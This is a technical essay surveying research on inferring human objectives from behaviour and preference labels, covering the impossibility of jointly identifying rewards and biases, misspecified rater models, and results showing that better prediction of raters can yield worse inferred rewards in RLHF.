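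These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture is about its complexity relative to the alternatives. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might simulate a person's wants and biases, in which case the true pair could be about as simple as the degenerate ones. A later essay, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else. But every program that generates the behaviour, including the shortest, contains details that the behaviour leaves open.

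If the conjecture is false, simplicity might rule out many wrong pairs, but it would still be a poor way to choose between the true pair and its reverse. Pairs that are about equally simple also need not be equally probable. If each extra bit of code halves a pair's probability, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter pair 1,024 times as likely. The proof doesn't show which of the two is shorter, and no later observation could correct a wrong choice.

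Developers can't treat two reward functions as interchangeable just because they predict the same choices, as the reversed solutions of the reliability models showed. Anyone can also rewrite a physical theory with two changes of sign that cancel out, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories always make the same predictions, physicists can use either.

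Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the problem. The indifferent planner doesn't use the reward, so a planner-reward pair containing it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function or a simple planner doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has at least one very simple part.

### Realistic limits on planners

The theorem allows any function to serve as a planner, including ones unlike any human mind. Requiring people's choices to respond sensibly to what they want rules out the indifferent and reversed planners. The first two explanations of the accuracy-and-length rater remain possible, however, because people plausibly value thorough answers and plausibly mistake length for quality.

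Tighter limits can be enough to identify a preference exactly. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider decisions such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If a doctor treats whenever the chance of a heart attack is at least 20%, the doctor must consider missing one four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Borderline cases reveal this threshold. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors who preferred correct decisions would act alike, and their choices would not reveal how they weigh the two errors.

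The method also works for some imperfect doctors, such as one who ignores part of the medical record but uses the best rule available without it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that researchers can still identify this doctor's trade-off if they know which rules the doctor considers, and under a smoothness condition even if they don't. The impossibility result doesn't apply because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, which excludes the reversed pair. They also assume that researchers know how likely a heart attack is in each case.

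A weaker assumption bounds how badly people choose without describing how they go wrong. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set an upper bound on the reward each person's behaviour could be losing, then keep every reward function that satisfies all the bounds. Adding people never enlarges this set, and with enough variety among them it narrows towards the reward functions that make the ideal behaviour best, even if nobody comes close to behaving ideally. But a reward function that values everything equally always stays in the set, since no behaviour loses anything under it, so Kim and colleagues need further steps to exclude it. The method also depends on the bounds being correct, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

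Most researchers specify the planner completely in advance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that economists and machine learning researchers independently arrived at nearly the same model, in which people maximise expected reward apart from random shocks. Even with the planner specified, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example with raters who see only part of what an AI system did. The developers know how these raters form beliefs and choose, but some reward functions consistent with the labels still rank the worst action first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that if the assumed planner is wrong, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting error.

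### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about reward functions or planners that observation alone cannot supply. They reason that people must share many of these assumptions, because people regularly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree.

Economists had already shown that one such assumption can be enough to identify a mistaken belief from choices. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), imagine someone who has just seen a coin land heads three times. Offered two bets on the next flip, she chooses one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails over one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. With a fair coin, the bet she turns down is worth $2.50 more on average. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and with no earlier flips she takes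 the better bet. If we assume that her desire for money doesn't depend on coin flips, she must believe that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

Once we know that she thinks tails is more likely after a run of heads, we can work out her other preferences. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She must like oranges better, since she accepted less fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of getting them. Someone could still insist that she enjoys betting on tails after heads, so this inference assumes that she doesn't. Arena's correction for answers on the left similarly assumes that nobody values an answer for its position.

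Another source of evidence is how a person reached a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. Either of these opposite goals explains the call. Seeing whether Alice calculated odds or studied Bob would distinguish them, provided the observer could tell which of her mental processes was which.

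Searching for a true pair also assumes that one exists. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without the mistakes. If a rater forms a preference on the spot, there may be nothing to reconstruct. But some choices seem to be mistakes by people's own standards. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then pointed out choices that broke those rules. Many participants revised their choices. Trusting the revised choice over the original is also a normative assumption, though most people would accept it.

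### Learning a bias from data

Researchers can try to learn a bias instead of specifying it in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, did this with simulated agents moving around a grid in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. This wasn't enough to avoid the impossibility result, so they also assumed either that they knew the agent's rewards on some grids or that the agent was close to optimal.

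The simulations included five biased agents, an optimal agent, and a noisy version of each. The myopic agent saw only nearby rewards. The naive agent gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones, while the sophisticated agent took detours to avoid such temptations. The overconfident agent underestimated the risk of slipping onto a bad square, and the underconfident agent overestimated it.

A neural network acted as the planner, turning a grid and its rewards into a policy. In the first method, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards. They then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards on 1,000 other grids until its output matched the agent's behaviour. In the second method, they trained the network to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that perfect planning with the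 inferred rewards would earn. The averages for the biased agents come from the paper's results for each agent.

| Method | Biased agents | Noisy biased agents | All 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 86.4% | 55.1% | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational agent | 74.8% | 83.6% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.5% | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.6% | 84.7% | 86.4% |
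| Learn both, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, largely because each assumption failed badly when it was wrong about noise. For agents without noise, learning the bias was no better than assuming the agent was unbiased. Learning helped most clearly for the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated agents, where learning from known rewards reached almost 99%, compared with about 76% when assuming noisy rationality.

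The network was also an imprecise planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with exact calculations that ignored bias, they recovered 95.3% on average for the biased agents without noise, more than any of the learned planners. They concluded that the benefit of learning a bias was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network to do it.

The last row of the table comes close to demonstrating the theorem. Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the method recovered almost nothing, yet it predicted behaviour best. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal and 62.0% for the one that learned from known rewards. The same order held for all five biased agents without noise.

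### Later attempts

Researchers still mostly avoid inferring rewards and biases together from behaviour alone. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers the attention biases of simulated drivers in real traffic scenes, but it assumes their rewards are known and leaves joint inference to future work.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) starts from tasks with known rewards, as Shah and colleagues' first method does. It trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network did at least as well as their first method for every agent and came close to the maximum.

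They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards, while robots that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the network could even learn from an arm that always reached for the wrong place, as long as the right place could be inferred from the wrong one.

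Known rewards supply the normative assumption here, and the method needs many of them. In the pick-and-place task with harder demonstrations, where the arm circled the wrong spot, the robot closed at most half the distance when it had 80 training tasks instead of 1,280. The behaviour must also be of the same kind in training and in use. For preference labels, developers would need pairs of answers whose true rewards they knew, and raters who judged those pairs the same way as all the others. A rater who checks the facts in short test questions but skims long essays would not meet that condition.

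## Can a model that predicts raters better infer their objective worse?

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the version of their method that best predicted the agents' moves recovered almost none of the reward. Much simpler models can also predict better while inferring worse, because predicting labels and inferring an objective depend on different features of a rater model.

Let m(x | θ) be the probability that a rater model gives to label x if the rater's objective is θ. A good predictor gives a high m(x | θ) to the labels that raters actually produce under their true objective. To infer the objective, developers use Bayes' rule:

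P(θ | x) = m(x | θ) P(θ) / the sum over θ′ of m(x | θ′) P(θ′).

Inferring the raters' objective depends on how m(x | θ) compares with the probability of the same label under rival objectives. Suppose a model also learns to predict how long raters take, which has nothing to do with their objective. Its predictions improve, but the new factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels out of the comparison.

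### A better predictor that points the wrong way

Suppose a person has one of two equally likely objectives and gives either label a or label b. Two models of this person, M1 and M2, are both wrong.

| | Person | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of label a under objective 1 | 60% | 90% | 49% |
| Chance of label a under objective 2 | 40% | 10% | 51% |
| Average log-likelihood | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.70 |
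| Correct guesses of the objective from one label | 60% | 60% | 40% |

M2's probabilities are off by only 11 points, compared with 30 for M1, so M2 predicts almost as well as a perfect model. But under M2, label a counts as weak evidence for objective 2, when it is actually evidence for objective 1. More labels from the same person make M2's inference worse. With 101 labels, M1 identifies the correct objective 98% of the time, while M2 gets it wrong 98% of the time.

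But M1 is overconfident. After one label, it assigns 90% probability to a guess that is right 60% of the time. If we score the probability assigned to the true objective instead of the best guess, M2 does better after one label because it doesn't strongly favor any objective. By 101 labels, M1 does much better on this measure too.

The same reversal can occur in the earlier example of accuracy and length. The rater picks the first answer with probability σ(2a + l), where a and l are its advantages in accuracy and length. Suppose a is either 0.4 or −0.4, l is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. One developer fits a reward function that depends on both features, and another fits one that depends only on accuracy.

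| | Reward from accuracy and length | Reward from accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | −0.55 | −0.64 |
| Labels predicted correctly | 70% | 65% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, if the rater values only accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, if the rater values both | 100% | 50% |

If length is only a shortcut, the worse predictor ranks every pair correctly and the better one performs at chance. The better predictor would score higher on held-out labels whether or not length is only a shortcut.

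However, leaving out a feature isn't generally safe. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt describes a model that infers how much people value different drinks from what they buy, without knowing the temperature outside. To fit purchases of cold drinks on warm days, the model may pull the values of all drinks closer together, or attribute the purchases to some other feature that correlates with warm weather. In the table, leaving out length doesn't harm the ranking because length is unrelated to accuracy.

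Sometimes a wrong objective barely reduces a model's predictive accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal would reduce its accuracy below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100. They consider the objection that a real person's work would show many signs of a purpose, which a model without the goal would miss. They find this reasonable but note that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences long predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

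Even a very large dataset doesn't guarantee that the best predictor is the right model. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) adjusted 20 neural networks for vision to predict 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one adjusted network at a time to simulate people's choices, refitted all 20 to the simulated data, and checked which predicted new choices best. The network that had generated the data predicted best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated choices. Prediction was still informative, since guessing would have identified the right network 5% of the time. But the adjustment that made each network fit people better also made the networks harder to tell apart. The study tested whether prediction could identify a way of representing pictures, not an objective, but developers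 who compare flexible rater models by held-out accuracy face a similar risk.

### Literal and pedagogic behaviour

A rater model can also be wrong about whether people are trying to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person *literal* if they simply act on their objective, and *pedagogic* if they act to show what it is. A *literal robot* infers the person's objective by assuming they are literal, and a *pedagogic robot* by assuming they are pedagogic.

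Suppose a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and wants to find out whether walking on the grass is fine too. If it is, a literal person crosses the grass half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses it to show the robot that it's fine. If it isn't, both stay on the pavement. The robot starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that grass is fine at 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it puts the chance at zero. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal learns less than it could have, while one that wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic rules out something that is true a third of the time.

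Milli and Dragan prove that the literal robot's mistake is the safer one. Let U(H, R) be the payoff when a person behaves as H and a robot as R. It might be the reward the robot earns or the accuracy of its inference, as long as both parties want it to be high. H₀ is the literal person and R₀ is the best possible robot for H₀. H₁ is the pedagogic person, who does at least as well with R₀ as the literal person does, and R₁ is the best possible robot for H₁. Then

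U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is best for its own kind of person. The middle step holds because teaching improves on acting literally. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person on any task. This holds even if the person is irrational, as long as their teaching is no worse than acting literally.

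The proof compares worst cases, in which a pedagogic robot can fall below U(H₀, R₀) but a literal robot can't. The pedagogic robot may still do better on average if most people teach, because the proof doesn't show whether its gain with pedagogic people exceeds its loss with literal ones.

### Sixty people in a gridworld

To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan reanalysed an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which 60 online participants moved around a small grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, each worth two cents. The other tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would watch their route and then move around a different grid, and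 they received the learner's points as a bonus. These teachers visited several safe colours and walked in loops over safe tiles more often than the first group.

Each robot started by assigning equal probability to all eight reward functions, updated these probabilities after every step, and guessed the most probable function at the end. In the literal model of a person, the probability of a step rises exponentially with the total reward that can follow it. The pedagogic model adds a bonus for every step that raises the probability a literal robot assigns to the true reward function. Earlier work had fitted the pedagogic model's parameters to people's behaviour.

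The robots' accuracy, from highest to lowest, had this order:

1. literal robot with teachers
2. pedagogic robot with teachers
3. literal robot with people acting for themselves
4. pedagogic robot with people acting for themselves.

As the proof predicts, the literal robot did better with teachers than the pedagogic robot did with people acting for themselves, and the difference was statistically significant. Surprisingly, although the pedagogic model predicted the teachers' steps better than the literal model did, the robot that used it inferred their rewards no better. The literal robot's small lead was not significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that the literal robot is better with teachers. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem must come from how real teachers differ from the model.

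Milli and Dragan first suspected that some teachers were not teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the participants who acted for themselves, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, about ten points below its accuracy with perfect teachers. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains part of the result, but in the simulation the pedagogic robot would have stayed ahead even after losing ten points, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

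### A better model of the teachers

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of teachers, but its inferences from real teachers became no more accurate. The new model was a mixture in which each step is pedagogic with probability α and literal otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the teachers best, and it predicted their steps far better than a purely pedagogic or purely literal model.

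Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 predicted much better than 0 or 1, which suggests that the improvement came from steps that were very unlikely under one of the two models. Suppose a teacher takes a step that has a probability of one in a million under the literal model and one in ten under the pedagogic model. Mixing in 1% of the pedagogic model raises the probability to about one in a thousand and adds 6.9 to the log-likelihood. A handful of such steps can greatly improve a model's predictive score, but they may provide little evidence about which of the eight reward functions is true.

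The best α also varied a good deal between individuals. The pedagogic robot reached 97% in simulations where everyone had an α of 0.5, but only 90% with the values estimated for each teacher.

Milli and Dragan also give a formal example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring the objective. A person has one of two objectives and shows one of three behaviours, and the data contain nine observations.

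| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations under objective 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observations under objective 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, objective 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, objective 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, objective 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model B, objective 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the nine observations four times the probability that model B does. Under both models, behaviours 1 and 3 reveal the objective with certainty, so only the three cases of behaviour 2 are in doubt. Starting from even odds, model A gives the true objective a probability of ½ each time, and the product is 0.125. Model B gives it ⅓ once and ⅔ twice, for a product of 0.148. (The paper prints the second product as (1/3)(2/3)³. That would be 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but the exponent should be 2.)

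Model B scores higher only because the prior is wrong. The prior treats the objectives as equally common, but objective 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, and model B's bias towards it happens to compensate. With the correct prior of one third to two thirds, model A's product rises to 0.148 and model B's falls to 0.128. If the prior is correct, no model can beat the correct model on this measure, on average. The result for M1 and M2 holds with a correct prior, but both models are wrong about the person. Better prediction can therefore go with worse inference only when the prior or the model is wrong, which is usually the case with raters.

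### Wrong about the options

A model can be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The purchase is no evidence of these preferences, because the shopper would have bought the only packet they noticed whichever of the two they preferred.

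Freedman and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a choice is evidence about an option's reward only relative to the other options. *Choice set misspecification* occurs when the person chooses from one set of options and the robot assumes another. The robot can detect the mistake if the person picks something outside the assumed set, so the researchers study cases where the person doesn't. They simulated people demonstrating a route across a grid with patches of lava. They drew six random combinations of actual and assumed options for each kind of error in each of four grids. Regret here is the true reward a robot loses by assuming the wrong options instead of the right ones, so negative regret means the wrong assumption helped.

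| Could the person choose the best option? | Options the robot assumes | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 | |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 | |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the robot usually chose the same best route anyway. Freedman and colleagues prove why the averages in the first two rows mirror each other. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, X and Y, then whatever a robot loses by assuming X when the truth is Y, it gains by assuming Y when the truth is X. The average regret is therefore zero if both situations are equally likely. A single error can still do harm, or it can help by making the robot more confident in the true reward function than the evidence justifies.

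The last row contains the reversals. In one case, the person had to choose between two long routes that crossed a lot of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed that every other available route was shorter and crossed less lava. The person therefore seemed to have picked the worst route, so the robot inferred that they wanted to walk far and through lava, when the true reward penalised both.

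More ordinary blind spots can also mislead a robot. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might on hearing the word "goal". The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and it wrongly concluded that the person had rejected that route. This mistake reduced the reward by 0.67. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted walker who sees at most four steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further away. A model that assumes noisy but far-sighted choices infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

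Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the reversals in the last row less likely. The advice works best when the person could have chosen the best option. It would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot assumed too many options and drew the opposite of the right conclusion. A robot that includes all of the person's real options is protected from a complete reversal only if the person had at least two different options.

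### From gridworlds to preference labels

The gridworld results come from demonstrations, in which a person acts and a robot watches. They are relevant to preference labels partly because research on both kinds of data uses the same model of people, as the talk *Optimized Misalignment* points out. Milli and Dragan's proof and the algebra of M1 and M2 don't depend on the kind of data.

These studies are weaker evidence about the size of the effects. A robot choosing among eight reward functions has a much easier task than a developer fitting a neural network to score any possible answer. Freedman and colleagues used only simulated people, and Milli and Dragan had 60 participants.

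Choice set misspecification should be a smaller problem for preference labels. Milli (2022) notes in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that the options in a comparison are the two the person sees, whereas anyone interpreting a demonstration has to guess what else the person could have done. But raters can still overlook an answer. Suppose raters are asked to pick the best of three answers and the third is the best, but 60% of them stop reading after the second and pick the first. If the rest pick the third, the standard model ranks the first answer above the third by ln(60/40), or 0.41. Shuffling the order for each rater would restore the right ranking here, with the best answer winning 80% of the choices. It would not help if raters skipped answers because of their length.

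Teaching also takes a different form when raters compare two answers. A teacher and a literal rater will usually both pick the better one, so teachers have less room for the detours they took in the grid. But a rater who wants to be clear may pick the better answer every time, even when the difference is slight, and under the Bradley–Terry formula such consistency implies a large gap in reward. Graded scales give teachers more room, since they can call an answer "far better" for emphasis.

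Instructions can also change how well a rater model predicts. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people who had learned about a particular preference model gave labels that fitted it better. Part of a model's accuracy may therefore reflect what raters were told.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) study a setting closer to that of language models acting as raters. They gave language models 24 personas with different priorities among their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, and had them play three games in which these aims conflict. The researchers' model estimates a player's preferences together with habits such as planning only one step ahead, repeating the last move and occasionally choosing at random. It predicted new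 choices better than more constrained models and a model of optimal planning. The preferences it inferred broadly matched the personas' priorities, but the differences varied between language models and games. These differences could be errors of inference, or the language models may not have fully adopted their personas.

None of these studies compares rater models on preference labels whose true objective is known, so we don't know how often a model that predicts raters better infers their objective worse in chatbot training. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in theory, small errors in a model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also finds conditions under which a more accurate human model improves the inferred reward.

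## When does a more accurate rater model give a more accurate objective?

Hong and colleagues consider a person who acts on a reward function with unknown parameters θ, such as the weights on accuracy and length. An observer fits θ to the person's choices by maximum likelihood, using a slightly wrong model of human behaviour. Hong and colleagues ask whether a small KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model guarantees a small error in θ.

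### A small error in the model and a large error in reward

A more accurate rater model doesn't guarantee a more accurate objective when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, a person could match the model arbitrarily closely in every situation and the squared error in θ, the inferred parameters of the objective, could still be more than half the largest error possible.

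The proof makes the person depart from the model exactly where the data are. In the paper's example, actions range from 0 to 1, and people with a higher θ get more reward from higher actions. The observer sees a single action very close to 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But if this person's θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose an action in a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still choose an action in it only about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence from the model is about 0.01. An observer who knew about this quirk would infer from the same action that θ is near 0.

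Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions. It can't happen in this form with preference labels, because a rater has only two options. A divergence of 0.01 on a pair then means the predicted probability is off by at most 7 percentage points. An error that small can still distort the inferred reward badly, but for a different reason.

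### A limit on the error

The paper's positive theorem needs two assumptions. One is that a single θ fits the person's choices best under the correct model. The other is that the person's behaviour and the assumed model are both *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, where c is above zero. Then

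E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̂)].

Here θ* is the true parameter and θ̂ is the fitted one. The person's behaviour is π* and the model's prediction of it is π̂, both calculated at θ*.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives this result. At θ*, the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the KL divergence, so fitting can lower the loss by no more than that. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least c, a point at distance d from the best fit has a loss at least cd²/2 higher. Therefore cd²/2 cannot exceed the divergence. This argument needs only the assumed model to be log-concave. (The published proof takes a longer route and contains a gap: it treats one term as a KL divergence, which can't be negative, but the term averages over the wrong distribution and can be.)

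Log-concavity roughly means that once an action starts to lose its appeal as a reward rises, it cannot regain it as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues show that this can fail even in a simple grid, where moving up is best when a certain reward is low or high but not when it is in between. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem if reward is a weighted sum of features, but its c can be tiny.

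Suppose reward is a weight w times an answer's accuracy, and two answers differ in accuracy by 1. The curvature is then σ(w)(1 − σ(w)), and c is its minimum over the weights that developers allow. The table assumes a divergence of 0.01.

| Weights allowed | c | Limit on the error in w | Largest error possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 2 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.045 | 0.67 | 6 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.0066 | 1.7 | 10 |
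| −10 to 10 | 0.000045 | 21 | 20 |

In the last row the theorem guarantees nothing, because its limit is larger than any possible error. Raters with a weight of 8 pick the better answer 99.97% of the time, and those with a weight of 10 pick it 99.995% of the time, so a very slight mistake about their behaviour can change the estimated weight a lot. Pairs that don't differ in a feature have the same effect, because they contribute no curvature for its weight.

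### Accuracy at the true reward

The theorem is consistent with the earlier examples in which a model that predicted labels better led to a worse inferred objective. It concerns the rater model's accuracy when given the true reward, which can differ from the accuracy measured on held-out labels using the fitted reward.

The accuracy-and-length rater picks the first answer with probability σ(2a + l). If length is only a shortcut, the true weights on accuracy and length are 2 and 0. At those weights, a Bradley–Terry model with both features predicts σ(2a), and its average divergence from the rater is 0.10 on the four kinds of pair used earlier. Fitting raises the weight on length from 0 to 1 and reduces the divergence to zero. The model would then look perfect on held-out labels, although its reward function ranks half the pairs wrongly. Developers can't calculate the 0.10 divergence without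 knowing the true reward.

A model that uses accuracy alone also predicts σ(2a) at the true reward, so it has the same divergence of 0.10, but its fitted reward ranks every pair correctly. Hong and colleagues' theorem shows that refining the human model lowers an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. The error itself can still rise within that bound, so the theorem doesn't support their claim that refining the model will "monotonically improve" the learned reward.

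### Simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues first tested the relationship on three small grids, where a simulated person could head for a distant goal or settle for a smaller reward nearby. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. Stronger biases led to larger divergences and larger errors in the inferred value of the goal, and small divergences went with small errors.

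The paper also derives very loose limits on the divergence that each bias can cause. For people who misjudge how often moves go astray, the limit is the size of the misjudgment times 2AR/(1 − γ)², where A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the weight on reward one step later. With the paper's five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000, so these limits do little to explain the encouraging results on the grids.

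For the human test, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play, then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's behaviour. The model they assumed for this inference mixed near-perfect play with the imitation program. The inferred position became more accurate as the program's share of the mixture increased.

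This supports the optimistic view only in a favourable case, where the sequence of models ends at the process that generated the data. Improvements to real rater models, such as adding length to the reward function, may not move them directly towards that process.

### Harmless departures from the model

Some mistakes about human behaviour do no harm even if they are large. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which ones. If the assumed model is f, the person's true way of acting is g and the true reward is R*, then with unlimited data an observer finds a reward function R̂ with

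f(R̂) = g(R*).

The mistake is harmless if every such R̂ agrees with R* on what matters, which could be which behaviour is best or, more strictly, how all possible behaviours rank. Skalse and Abate prove that a mistake is harmless exactly when the person behaves as f would predict for an altered reward function that still agrees with R* on what matters.

They apply this to three standard models. An *optimal* person always takes a best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* person takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, assuming optimal actions afterwards. A *maximum-causal-entropy* person maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably.

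| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the best behaviour | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A different overall noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A different weight on the bonus |

Even when the optimal model is correct, it doesn't recover the whole ranking, for the same reason that flawless raters in the earlier gamble revealed only an order. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more error in its assumptions. It identifies the best behaviour even when a person's mistakes follow a completely different formula, as long as their most frequent choice is the right one.

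None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate γ or a wrong account of what actions lead to. An observer can't distinguish a reward function from one that also adds, at each step, γ times a score for the new situation minus the score for the old one. With the right γ, these additions are harmless because they cancel along any route, but with a different γ they don't cancel and can change which route is best. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

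For preference labels, each pair of answers can be treated as a situation with two actions. The condition for preserving the best behaviour then requires raters to pick the better answer more than half the time on every pair. The rater with the length shortcut violates this condition on the pair where the better answer is shorter, because they pick the worse one 55% of the time. The results also assume that the fitted model can reproduce the observed choices. A model with one reward per answer may be unable to do this, as in the earlier example where 60% of raters preferred A to B but the fitted reward put B first.

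The stricter condition also matters when developers compare chatbots across many prompts. Suppose raters have a discrimination of 0.5 on maths and 2 on style. One chatbot is better by 1 on every maths prompt and worse by 0.5 on every style prompt, so over equal numbers of both it is better by 0.25 on average. A plain Bradley–Terry fit halves the maths gap and doubles the style gap, which makes it look worse by 0.25 on average. The fit still has the right winner in every pair, and the average is wrong only because the noise level varies between prompts.

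### How sensitive is the inferred reward?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. They object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. If two answers have rewards of 0.01 and 0, swapping the rewards reverses the ranking but produces only a tiny squared distance. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 produces a much larger distance without changing the ranking.

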